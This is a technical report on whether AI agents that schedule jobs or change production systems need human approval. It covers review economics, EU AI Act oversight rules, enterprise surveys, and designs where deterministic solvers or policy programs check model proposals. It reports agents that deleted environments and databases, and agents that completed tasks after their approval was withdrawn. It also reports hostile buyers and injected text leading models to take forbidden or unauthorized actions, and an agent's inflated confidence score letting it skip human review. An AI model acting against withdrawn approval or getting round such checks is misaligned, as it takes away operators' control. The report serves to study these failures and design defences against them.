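The two columns differ only in how well the reviewers do their job, yet the review saves money in one and loses money in the other. It breaks even when reviewers prevent 30% of the harm. Even perfect reviewers would prevent only $500 of harm per change, so under these assumptions any review that costs more than $500 would lose money.

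The value of p should be the chance of harm that remains after other safeguards. If a deterministic check already stops half of the harmful changes, p falls from 1% to 0.5%, and a reviewer who catches 60% of the rest prevents $150 of harm, exactly what the review costs. Making deletions recoverable lowers H instead. If the ability to restore data reduces the average harm from $50,000 to $20,000 while p stays at 1%, the same reviewer prevents $120 of harm, less than the review costs. Investment in checks and recovery therefore weakens the economic case for approval, which may explain why Google can consider removing it where a small company with one set of backups should not.

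During an outage, the cost of delay, d, can be much larger than the other terms. If downtime costs $1,000 a minute and approval takes ten minutes, a review costs at least $10,000. A hurried repair may also be riskier than a routine change, so suppose the probability of harm, p, is 10%. If reviewers catch 60% of harmful repairs, approval is worthwhile only if a harmful repair would cost more than about $167,000. A faulty service restart would probably cost less than that, while a repair that destroyed customers' records may well cost more.

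Using the average risk for all changes can also lead a team to miss the best policy, which may be to review only some of them. Suppose the 1% chance of harm comes from two groups. Nine changes in ten are minor edits with a 0.1% chance of harm, and the tenth is a change to permissions or storage with a 9.1% chance. With a 60% catch rate, review prevents $30 of harm per minor edit and $2,730 per risky change. Reviewing everything gains $150 per change overall, as before. Reviewing only the risky tenth gains $258, because the team no longer pays for reviews of minor edits, which cost more than the harm they prevent. This policy requires the team to tell the two groups apart beforehand, and if an agent mislabels a risky change as a minor edit, that change will skip the review it needs.

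The hardest quantity to estimate is c, the share of harmful changes that reviewers catch. A rejected change never runs, so nobody can be certain that it would have done harm. Operators can count the harmful changes that reviewers let through, but they can't calculate c from that count alone. Zhang and colleagues note that better interfaces change what operators can safely approve, which suggests that c depends as much on the review procedure as on the reviewer. c may also fall as the number of reviews grows, so a result calculated at 60 changes a day may not hold at 240.

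### What the formula leaves out

Reviewers also block good changes. If they wrongly reject 5% of harmless changes and each rejection costs $5,000 in lost or repeated work, the loss averages about $248 per change. This turns the $150 gain in the table's first column into a $98 loss. The approval step tested by Wang and colleagues reduced the number of completed tasks, which suggests that such losses can be substantial. An operator can subtract this loss from the left side of the formula, but estimating it requires a record of which rejected proposals turned out to be sound.

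Rare catastrophes make the average harm misleading. If 100 of 10,000 changes are harmful, and 99 of those cost $10,000 each while one costs $4.01 million, the average harmful change costs $50,000. Reviewers who catch 60 of the small failures but miss the large one prevent only $60 of harm per change reviewed, which is less than the review costs. Reviewers who catch the large one and 59 small ones have the same 60% catch rate but prevent $460 per change. The formula therefore works only if reviewers are as good at catching disasters as they are at catching small failures. They could be better at catching disasters, since an order to delete a production database stands out, or worse, since few of them will have seen a disaster developing.

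An operator may not know that the large loss is possible. If each change has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing it, a company that has made 5,000 changes has about a 61% chance of never having seen it. From its records, the company would estimate an average harm of $10,000 and conclude that review is not worth the money. The size of the loss also matters more to some companies than others. A $4 million loss might mean an ordinary bad quarter for one company but put another out of business. The second company should pay more than the average loss to avoid it, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to get back.

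The formula also treats changes as independent, which is more accurate for a department of engineers than for an agent. Ten engineers will misread a confusing setting in different ways or at different times, but one agent may misread it the same way in 50 services in a single afternoon. Services that would normally take over each other's traffic then fail together, and the total damage can exceed 50 times the usual harm from one faulty change. A reviewer who accepts the mistaken setting in the first service will probably also accept it in the other 49, so a catch rate of 60% can mean that the reviewer stops either nearly all of the faulty changes or nearly none.

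The agent's errors and the reviewer's can also share a cause. CNCF expects agents to prepare a risk report for each manual review, with a simple score and a recommendation to proceed or stop. If an agent mistakes a dangerous change for a safe one and also writes the report, the reviewer will get a reassuring report about a dangerous change. Papapanagiotou and colleagues address a related problem in software development by requiring strict separation between the agent that writes code and the agent that tests or reviews it. Separation probably helps less when both agents run on the same model, because the model could have the same blind spot in both roles.

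The calculation can still help an operator rule out approvals that would not be worthwhile at any plausible catch rate. The operator can then use other means to decide on changes that could bankrupt the company or fail in many places at once. For those changes, limiting how much a single action can affect may be more useful than either approval or a better estimate of H.

### When European law requires human oversight

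Developers can choose between human approval and delegation by comparing their drawbacks only where the law allows both. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines by their purpose. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier of such a system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that the Article requires them to be able to interpret the output correctly, decide against using it, override it, and interrupt the system, for example with a stop button.

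The stop must halt the system in a safe state, according to the wording quoted in SafeguardsAI's *EU AI Act Implementation Guide*. That can be difficult for infrastructure. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a database, neither copy may be complete, so a button that only ends the agent's process would not be enough.

None of these duties is a general requirement that a person approve every action. A high-risk agent could act by default and still comply if its overseers understood what it was doing and could override and stop it. *Recital 73*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for systems to have, where appropriate, built-in constraints that they cannot override. European law thus uses all the ways of keeping people in control, without singling out human approval.

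Few agents that schedule jobs or deploy software will fall under Article 14. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists three conditions that an infrastructure system must meet to be covered. The system must be intended as a safety component. It must help to run critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or a utility that provides water, gas, heat or power. And an EU member state must have designated the organization that uses it as a critical entity under a separate law, the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. Critical digital infrastructure includes cloud computing and data centre services, so a large cloud provider could meet the last two conditions for everything it runs.

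The first condition excludes most of its agents. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as one that serves to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. Under its preamble, a system does not fulfil a safety function if its only purpose is one such as performance optimization, service efficiency or automation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples for digital infrastructure: a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk, but systems that manage trouble tickets, optimize a network or predict its load are not.

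The draft guidelines base the high-risk classification on physical harm to people or physical damage to property. By that standard, agents like those that deleted Amazon's environment and PocketOS's database would probably not be covered by the high-risk rules, however expensive their mistakes, but an agent that a designated operator uses to shut down overheating machines before they catch fire probably would be. The legal definition of high risk therefore differs from the operator's own, and Article 14 may not require human oversight of an agent that could ruin the company running it.

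Under the Commission's draft guidelines, an operator also cannot take a system out of the high-risk class simply by adding a human approver, because the class depends on what the system is for. The type of human involvement matters only as evidence that the system performs a narrow or preparatory task, which can qualify it for an exemption. Dividing the work among several agents does not avoid the high-risk class either if their linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. The draft dates from May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. Its companion document, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), states that such guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

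Article 14 does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. One reason for the delay was that suppliers lacked technical standards to follow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had just appeared and that the rest were still in development.

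Systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agents may not stay exempt for long, because operators tend to replace an agent's underlying model whenever a better one appears, and a regulator could plausibly treat a new model as a significant change.

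### What companies say they plan

The law does not address most of these agents, so companies have to decide for themselves. Two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat suggest that some have become more cautious. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 75% of organizations that deploy autonomous agents either let them make some production changes based on automated tests alone or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, the share was 56%. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42% over the same period.

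The August figure of 56% combines two groups. Of the organizations deploying agents, 32% already let agents make changes without review, but only for specific low-risk agents or types of change. The other 24% were still working towards this, and could abandon their plans more easily than a working system. Neither answer means that a company trusts its agents with production in general.

The August survey had 140 respondents, including the 16% whose organizations deploy no autonomous agents, so the percentages are based on about 118 answers. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points, and this sample was not random. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of readers and panel members in the two months, and people in both groups chose whether to take part. The difference between the surveys may therefore reflect who answered as well as any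 change in opinion.

Plumb considers whether a different mix of job roles explains the drop. People with the final say over AI purchases made up 44% of the July sample and 53% of the August sample. But among people with that authority whose organizations deploy agents, the share that allowed or planned unreviewed changes also fell, from 88% to 61%, so the mix of roles does not explain the drop. Other differences between the samples, such as company size or industry, still could. In the same surveys, the use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools apparently rose from 31% to 59% in a single month. Companies seldom adopt software that fast, so it seems more likely that the two groups differed from the start. The fall from 75% to 56% is better evidence that opinion is unsettled than of how far it moved.

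Spending priorities hardly changed between July and August. The share of respondents who expected human review to get the largest increase in reliability spending went from 31% to 30%. Production monitoring tools came second in both months.

The surveyed companies have reason to doubt automated tests. Of the respondents whose organizations test AI before release, 61% reported that in the past year at least one agent or language-model feature had passed those tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. But a person may also have approved many of those releases, so the figure is not evidence that human reviewers would have caught the failures.

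## Agents that propose schedules while another component decides

A company that trusts neither an unsupervised agent nor an overworked reviewer can have a language model suggest what the cluster should do and let a conventional program, such as a scheduler, an optimizer or a set of admission rules, decide. The program can check every suggestion using almost no computing time. But the model still influences the result, and the extent of its influence depends on what it is allowed to suggest.

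### Why schedulers rarely call a language model for each job

Cloud data centres place virtual machines, the software-defined computers that customers rent, several times every second, according to Worah and Maas in *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (2025). A language model takes seconds to reply. If five requests arrived each second and each reply took three seconds, about 15 more requests would arrive before the model had dealt with the first. An operator could run the calls in parallel, but several calls using the same list of free machines might then pick the same one.

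Even ordinary delays cause trouble in a large cluster. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a developer of language models, describes a cluster whose largest jobs use around 10,000 AI chips. Slow responses from the database that held the cluster's records stretched job placement to tens of minutes, so the developer switched to a faster database. The cluster's scheduler is rule-based. To make room for a higher-priority job, it evicts the jobs whose removal displaces the least work.

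The obstacle is the size of language models, not machine learning itself. Worah and Maas's LAVA algorithm repeatedly predicts how long each virtual machine will last and uses the predictions to pack machines efficiently.

Variable output is a second problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Workload Mapping and Scheduling* (2025) tested a range of models on the same scheduling problem. Every model assigned all the tasks, but the schedules often changed when an identical prompt was repeated. Some models also underestimated transfer delays or missed conflicts over resources. The paper calls the schedules "near-feasible", but a schedule must fully satisfy a capacity limit, since a plan that needs 101 processors will not run on 100. Those models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer such mistakes. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tests whether newer models obey scheduling constraints without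 help from a solver. It makes each model always pick its most probable next word so that the same problem will give the same schedule, but the experiments on agent randomness found that this setting does not guarantee identical runs.

Some researchers let a language model choose each job. Jadhav, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM-Based Reasoning for Multiobjective HPC Job Scheduling*, built such a scheduler for supercomputers, where a job may run for hours and a delay of a few seconds matters little. But according to *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, their design still includes a separate module that enforces the constraints. Response time is therefore only part of the reason for dividing the work, since designers still want another component to guarantee the limits even when a model is fast enough.

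### Turning a request into preferences

A model can translate what a user wants into terms that the scheduler can already use. *Cluster Workload Allocation* (Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko, 2026) describes a prototype for Kubernetes in which users attach a plain-language hint to a job, such as a request to run it near the other copies of the same program. Kubernetes first applies its hard rules, discarding every machine that lacks, say, the required type of processor. The language model converts the hint into one or more preferences from a fixed list, and a formula uses these to score the remaining machines.

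The best models identified the full set of preferences in more than 95% of test hints. In six test scenarios, the prototype placed jobs at least as well as standard Kubernetes configurations. The tests used eight simulated machines, and each placement had to wait for the model's reply. Sliwko and Mizeria-Pietraszko say the system is not ready for production and suggest running the interpretation of hints separately from job placement.

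With this design, a misread hint can send a job to a slower machine but never to an incompatible one. That protection depends on users putting their requirements in the hard rules. If a hospital team writes "keep this in Europe" in the hint field, the scheduler treats what may be a legal obligation as a preference, and it may send patient data to another continent when the European machines are busy.

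*Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* describes SchedMate, which supplies information to an existing scheduler. Its language models read source code, logs and records of past jobs to estimate how long a new job will take and to diagnose failures. SchedMate can also cancel a poor decision to put two jobs on the same hardware, which gives the model a limited veto over the scheduler.

### Proposing schedules for an optimizer to check

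LLMSched gives the model a larger role. According to Wu and colleagues, its language model takes the cluster's load, the dependencies between tasks and the service each task requires as input, then proposes which machine should run each task. An optimizer refines these proposals using integer linear programming, which finds the best set of whole-number choices within fixed limits. They tested LLMSched on records from production clusters. They also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed, which was necessary to tell whether the gains came from the model or the optimizer.

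A small example shows how the work divides. Jobs A, B and C request 40, 30 and 50 processors on a cluster that has 100. The model reads the three descriptions and ranks A as the most urgent, then C, then B, which earns them 3, 2 and 1 points. Let *a*, *b* and *c* equal 1 if the solver starts the job and 0 if the job waits. The solver then looks for the largest value of 3*a* + *b* + 2*c* for which

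**40*a* + 30*b* + 50*c* ≤ 100**

| Jobs started together | Processors | Within capacity? | Points if the model ranks A, C, B | Points if the model ranks B, A, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 70 | Yes | 4 | 5 |
| A and C | 90 | Yes | 5 | 3 |
| B and C | 80 | Yes | 3 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 120 | No | Rejected | Rejected |

With the first ranking, the solver starts A and C and leaves 10 processors idle while B waits. With the second ranking, it starts A and B and leaves 30 idle. If the model had labeled all three critical, the solver would still have rejected starting them together.

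### Setting parameters for a faster scheduler

A model can also adjust a few settings of a fast scheduler and leave individual placements to the scheduler. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (Zakerian, 2026) tested this in a simulation of self-driving vehicles that send computing tasks to nearby servers. Some tasks, such as detecting obstacles, are time-critical, while others, such as map updates, can fail without endangering anyone.

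The fast scheduler uses only arithmetic. It collects tasks in groups of 40 and sorts each group with time-critical tasks first, then by nearest deadline within each class. Every server reports when it could finish a task, and the scheduler picks the server with the earliest time. It drops a task that no server can finish before the deadline.

Agents running on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, set the scheduler's parameters once per group. Each server's agent sets how that server bids for tasks. A broker agent chooses how to break ties and whether to drop low-priority tasks early when they cannot finish in time. A monitor agent reviews the results after every second group and may change how strictly the scheduler follows deadlines or how far it defers low-priority work. Replies must fit a fixed format, so the scheduler receives either valid settings or a detectable error. If a reply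 is late, the scheduler keeps its previous settings.

Any improvement might come from the language model's reasoning or from changing the settings as conditions change. To separate these effects, Zakerian also ran the scheduler with a bandit algorithm. This algorithm tries settings, records how well each works and favours the better ones, while still sampling those it has tried least. It could change the same parameters as the agents, with the same authority and on the monitor's review schedule.

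Zakerian ran 60 simulations of 200 tasks each. Under steady load, the scheduler with fixed settings completed 90.2% of time-critical tasks on time, compared with 83.8% for the best of 15 other methods. Neither the bandit, at 90.1%, nor the language model improved on this. The trade-off was that the scheduler completed only 73.1% of low-priority tasks, a lower share than any of the 15 other methods. Zakerian then added either a surge of 40 urgent safety-critical tasks or a server failure.

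| Who sets the parameters | Time-critical tasks completed in a surge | p-value | Time-critical tasks completed in a server outage | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed settings) | 75.73% | – | 88.10% | – |
| Bandit | 75.69% | 0.571 | 87.96% | 0.223 |
| Language-model agents, every group | 76.26% | 0.004 | 88.24% | 0.313 |
| The same agents plus the monitor | 76.33% | 0.005 | 88.05% | 0.916 |

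The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method performed the same as fixed settings. Only the language-model agents made a clear difference, and only in the surge. They gained about half a percentage point, or slightly less than one extra time-critical task per simulation. An optimizer that knew every arrival in advance would have completed about 83% of these tasks, so the agents achieved about 7% of the possible improvement. A simple change to the scheduler achieved more under steady load. Picking at random among the servers that could meet a deadline, instead of always picking the fastest, raised completion of time-critical tasks from 89.6% to 91.7%.

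The comparison with the bandit is also uneven. A bandit needs many tries to learn, and this one had at most two per simulation. It ran on the same schedule as the monitor, and adding the monitor changed little. The gain came from agents that acted on all five groups. A language model does have a real advantage over a bandit, because it can respond sensibly to a surge the first time one occurs. But so can a hand-written rule that defers low-priority work when critical tasks start to miss their deadlines, and Zakerian did not test one.

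In a separate measurement, one simulation needed 27 live calls, which took an average of 3.0 seconds each. Zakerian concludes that at realistic arrival rates the replies would come too late for the group that prompted them. The main experiment used stored replies, so the half-point gain probably does not reflect this delay, which would matter most in a sudden surge. For an operator, the strongest argument for this design is safety, because the agents could change so few settings that even the worst combination could not assign a task to the wrong server or refuse a time-critical task that some server could finish.

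### Writing a rule that engineers adopt

A model can also finish its work before scheduling begins, by writing the rule the scheduler will follow. Google used its coding agent AlphaEvolve to do this for Borg. An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a description of the problem, a first version of a program and a way to score the results. Google's Gemini models propose changes, an automated evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the better versions become the starting point for the next round. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* reports that for Borg, the program was the rule that ranks machines for a task, and the evaluator was a simulator built from past workloads.

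The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), and by May 2025 it had been in production for more than a year. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be like adding 7,000. A scheduler can waste capacity when, for example, it fills a machine's processors and leaves memory that no other task can use. The 0.7% figure is Google's own, and the announcement does not explain how the company measured it. Google Cloud repeats it when marketing the agent.

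Other researchers have also had language models write scheduling rules. For example, *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing Through Language Agents* presents MiCo, for placing virtual machines. But among the scheduling and resource-management systems of this kind that *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* compares, only AlphaEvolve is reported to be in production use. Google DeepMind's update a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), gives no new figure for Borg but describes similar work elsewhere. The agent took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's database Spanner writes to storage by 20%. Since July 2026, any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve by supplying an existing algorithm and a goal (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve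 widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

This division avoids most of the problems of calling a model for each job. The finished rule is ordinary code, so it runs quickly and treats identical cases identically. Engineers can read it, test it on last month's jobs and withdraw it if it performs badly. Google DeepMind cites readability and predictability as advantages of the Borg rule. Human review also becomes practical, since a week spent checking one rule can cover millions of placements.

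However, a mistake that reviewers miss affects all of those placements. The rule's quality also depends on the score used to select it. If the simulator's past workloads contain no sudden surge, a rule that packs machines too tightly to absorb one may get an excellent score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which studied experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. Engineers who adopt a rule therefore need to review the simulator and the score as well as the code.

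### Policy programs for admission

Operators can divide admission in the same way, with an agent submitting requests and a deterministic policy program accepting or rejecting them. The program applies the same written rules to every request, no matter who wrote the request. Suppose an agent submits a batch job at production priority because the job is described as urgent. If the team isn't allowed to use that priority, the program rejects the job without reading the description.

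Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecoms company Orange, described such a system for CNCF in June 2026. Orange is developing agents that respond to security threats, and one of them reviews the actions that others propose. Berroubache warns against putting the safety rules in that reviewer's prompt. Orange instead wrote them for Open Policy Agent and Kyverno, two programs that evaluate requests against coded policies. Engineers can test these policies, review each change and restore an earlier version. The verdict is to execute the action, reject it or pass the case to a human analyst. The case goes to an analyst if the action would affect too much of the system or touch a listed sensitive component, or if the reviewer's confidence is too low.

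A fixed rule can still depend on a model's judgement. At Orange, one agent classifies the threat before the policy check, and the reviewing agent supplies its own confidence score for the last condition. The program always gives the same verdict for the same confidence score, but an overconfident agent would report a score high enough to bypass the human analyst. The other two conditions are harder to get around because they depend on facts about the system. Orange was still rolling out the platform, and Berroubache gives no error rates.

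A language model that issues the verdict itself can judge things that nobody has managed to express as a formula. In *Organizational Control Layer*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of check on agents that negotiate sales with simulated buyers. Some rules were simple limits, such as a minimum price. Without any control, a seller running on GPT-5.4-mini broke such a rule in 88% of 50 negotiations with hostile buyers. When a program checked each offer and replaced those below the minimum, the seller broke none, and the share of negotiations that ended in a valid deal rose from 12% to 96%.

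Fixed limits were much less effective in another test, where violations included a seller's promise to reveal private information. Shi and colleagues deliberately gave the seller, now running on the model Qwen-plus, weak instructions. Hostile buyers obtained a forbidden action in 57.0% of negotiations despite the fixed limits. The team then used a language model to draft more rules from observed failures and to judge whether new proposals broke those rules.

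| Rules in force (Qwen-plus) | Negotiations with hostile buyers that led to a violation | Negotiations with honest buyers that included a wrongly blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits only | 57.0% | 0% |
| Fixed limits and three rules that passed testing | 31.1% | 0% |
| Fixed limits and one rule from each of 26 groups of candidates | 28.9% | 13.3% |

Testing the rules first reduced protection by about two percentage points and eliminated all the wrongful blocks seen in 45 negotiations with honest buyers. Violations remained common even with the added rules. A language model decided what counted as a violation, so its mistakes affect every row of the table.

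In this design, learned rules can add restrictions but cannot relax the fixed limits, which seems a sensible way for an operator to combine the two. A language model may block a request that the policy program would accept, including some good requests, but persuading the model cannot override the program's rejection. Shi and colleagues apply the same principle to the rules themselves. A model can propose a new rule, but it takes effect only after it passes tests.

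### The same division in telecom networks

Network operators have reached a similar arrangement. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues review, language models interpret requests, gather evidence and draft configuration changes. Controllers, verification programs and authorization procedures then determine which changes reach the network. Response time is also one of the reasons for this division. In *AURA*, a design for future mobile networks, a language model in the cloud sets goals, while learning agents at the base stations, which respond faster, choose the actions.

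Zhang and colleagues describe network control along five separate dimensions: how a system decides, how it adapts, what it knows, how it exchanges information with operators and how much control they give it. A simple rule that reroutes traffic when a link fails may be allowed to act alone even where a sophisticated planner can only advise. Zhang and colleagues also caution against treating optimization as a primitive precursor to machine learning, because optimizers can be easier to audit and better at respecting constraints.

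Having another component decide provides less assurance in a network than in the example with three jobs. A cluster scheduler can check processor capacity by adding up a few numbers, but an operator checking a routing change may need a model of how traffic will respond, and that model can be wrong.

### How much power stays with the proposer

One objection is that the agent really decides in all these systems, because the solver only works out the consequences of what the agent tells it. The three-job example partly supports this. If B's owner writes that the director wants the job treated as urgent and the model accepts the claim, the ranking changes from A, C, B to B, A, C, and the solver delays C instead of B. Both schedules fit within 100 processors, so both pass the capacity check. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models reshape the set of possible decisions even when another program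 makes the final choice. In L2D2, one of the systems they review, the language model writes the reward that a second learning program tries to maximize, so the model largely defines what counts as a good schedule.

But the objection overstates the model's influence, because no ranking can start all three jobs at once or admit a job that exceeds its team's quota. The model's remaining influence depends on what it controls. In the vehicle experiment, where the model could change only a few settings, it moved the results by half a percentage point. A model that supplies a shortlist has more power, because the solver may never consider a schedule that the model left out. The solver can examine every combination of three jobs itself, but it may need a shortlist when there are thousands. An operator can then require that the shortlist always include the schedule that the ordinary rules would produce.

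Fixed rules can also limit influence that builds up over time. Suppose new jobs like A and C arrive every day and the model always ranks B last, perhaps because B's team writes terse descriptions. Every schedule passes the capacity check, but B never runs. If the solver adds one point for each day a job has waited, B has 3 points on the third day. A and B together then score 6, more than any other pair that fits, so B starts by the third day. People should also write the solver's objective, because a solver that maximized the number of busy processors would choose A and C however the model ranked the jobs.

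However little power the model has, a schedule can wrongly pass a feasibility check if the model supplies the wrong numbers. If the model copies job C's request as 5 processors instead of 50, the three jobs appear to need 75 processors when they actually need 120, and the solver starts them all. The solver should therefore take each request directly from the job's record.

A correct answer can also become outdated. A and C need 90 processors, but if another program takes 20 after the check, only 80 remain. Wu and colleagues propose tying an approved action to reserved resources or to a specific version of the system's state, so that the action fails safely if the state has changed. They also warn that hostile text can lead a model to make a well-formed request that nobody authorized, which a capacity check will accept if there is room.

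Finally, a solver applies only the constraints that someone has entered. If nobody has written a rule to keep the two copies of a payment service apart, it may put them in the same rack, where a single power failure would stop both. An engineer reviewing the schedule might notice the problem, but only if the schedule shows which rack each machine is in.

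## Making human approval effective

Human approval is effective only if it controls what the system executes and the reviewer can judge the proposal. An engineer who reviews a schedule may notice a problem that a solver would miss, but this does not help if the software runs the job after the engineer rejects it. A tired engineer may also approve a disastrous change.

### One release, from proposal to execution

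Suppose an agent proposes at 10:00 to release version 12 of the fraud-detection model. An engineer reads the test results and clicks "Approve", and an approval service records the decision. The agent prepares the release and waits for a free slot. At 10:20 it sends the request to the deployment service, which starts using the new model to check customers' payments. Several things can go wrong between the proposal and the release.

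| Fault | How it affects the fraud model | Why an ordinary check may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The approval becomes stale | At 10:05, someone edits the file that sets how suspicious a payment must look before the model blocks it | Version 12 itself has not changed |
| The engineer revokes the approval | At 10:10, the engineer learns that the training data was faulty and withdraws consent | The deployment service checks the model file, not the approval |
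| The approval covers a different version | The engineer approved "the latest build", and by 10:20 a newer build has that label | A valid approval for releasing this model exists |
| The decision never reaches the component that acts | The engineer clicks "Reject", but no later step reads the answer | The log shows that an engineer reviewed the release |

These faults can occur without an attacker or a misbehaving agent. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, collected 17 published security advisories about approval faults that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something had changed, such as the contents of an approved script, but the product still treated the approval as valid. Thirteen of the 17 concern a single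 product, so the collection shows which kinds of fault occur but not how common they are.

### Checking the approval when the change takes effect

Santos-Grueiro's remedy, commit-time authorization, puts the decisive check at the last point where the system can still withhold the change. The deployment service would release the fraud model only if an approval met all of these conditions:

- The approval is still in force and names this exact release, including the model file and the place where it will run.
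- The facts behind the approval, such as the version of the settings file, are still current.
- Any step the approval depends on, such as a second engineer's consent, is complete.
- The request that reached the deployment service matches the approved one.
- Nobody has cancelled the workflow that sent the request.

A single approval has to meet every condition for release. Suppose an engineer gives approval 3 for version 7 of the settings file. The file then changes to version 8, and the engineer gives approval 4 for it but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks the conditions separately would find that approval 3 is in force and that approval 4 matches the current settings, so it would release the model even though no approval in force covers version 8.

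The deployment service must also check the approval and make the change in one indivisible operation. If it checks first and then switches the payments, the engineer can revoke the approval in between.

That is harder when separate services hold the approvals and carry out the releases. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a pass that covers only the exact change, works once and expires quickly. The deployment service uses up the pass as it makes the change. If the engineer revokes the approval after the approval service issues the pass, it remains usable until it expires, so a shorter lifetime makes revocation more effective. But a very short lifetime can block legitimate work. In tests on cloud machines with 16 simultaneous requests for different targets, about 96% of the changes finished with a pass that lasted 0.1 seconds, and nearly all finished with one that lasted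 0.3 seconds.

When all 16 requests concerned the same target, only one succeeded, because the first change created a new version and made the other 15 approvals out of date. That is correct if each approval depended on the old version, but a busy team may have to approve the same work repeatedly. Tying approvals only to the facts that matter reduces this problem. In one set of tests, approvals tied to a counter for the whole service blocked nine harmless changes, while narrower approvals let all nine through. Delay is a minor concern, since Santos-Grueiro's program added an average of less than a thousandth of a second to a process that took about a twentieth of a second.

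### Warning the agent is not enough

Santos-Grueiro tested whether capable agents would notice a withdrawn approval and stop. The test used five models and 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as an update to a support ticket. The agents' instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The table shows how often each agent still completed the task when the service did not check for valid authority.

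| Model | No signal | Agent receives a notice | Agent can look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's service refused some requests. Notices worked very well for the three strongest models, but a status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did in 12.

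A notice can also come too late. In tests with LangChain, a software framework for building agents, the facts changed after the agent requested a write but before a simulated reviewer approved it. LangChain then executed the write without giving the model another turn, so even a perfectly obedient model could not have stopped it. All 28 such writes went ahead without commit-time checks, and none did with them.

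A coding experiment most closely resembled the fraud-model release. Agents had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it, but their permission to publish to production was silently revoked during the task. GPT, Fable and Sonnet completed a combined 12 runs with each of two versions of the release service. When the service checked only the state of the code, all 12 releases went through, and the code passed its tests every time. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all 12. In 11 of the blocked runs, the agent then followed its instructions to publish to a staging environment, for which it had separate permission. In the other run, it stopped.

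The perfect blocking rate is unsurprising because the service enforced the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to judge the outcome. The service also let through all 12 releases whose approval was still valid, which is a more informative result. The method still depends on people declaring which facts matter. If nobody lists the settings file as a condition of the approval, the service will release the model even after someone edits that file.

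### Lost approvals and ignored rejections

An approval can also fail because the system never does the approved work. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models stopped rejected work and finished approved work. They gave three models 100 simulated customer-service cases each and ran every case twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. The models never carried out a rejected action, but they left 7 of the 300 approved cases unfinished.

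Deng and colleagues ran another 3,300 episodes in which the customer approved the action, and the models completed 3,232 of them (97.9%). In the earlier cases, one agent had cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. On a matched set of tasks, restating the exact approved action raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions from 142 to 150 out of 150. But the gain came from only three tasks, and the other two models showed no clear benefit.

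Deng and colleagues found larger losses in the software that runs the agents. When Google's Agent Development Kit received two approvals in one combined reply, it carried out only one of them, in every task tested. Another framework, CrewAI, recorded approvals correctly but did not always put the approved step back in the queue after a pause, so it omitted 336 of 672 approved actions. These were repeated tests of the same scheduling fault, so the 50% rate is weak evidence of how often a CrewAI user would encounter it. After the scheduling code was repaired, CrewAI completed all 672 actions.

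A lost approval can be as serious for an operator as an ignored rejection. If the new fraud model starts blocking honest customers and an engineer's approval to roll back to version 11 is lost, the blocking continues until someone notices that the rollback never happened.

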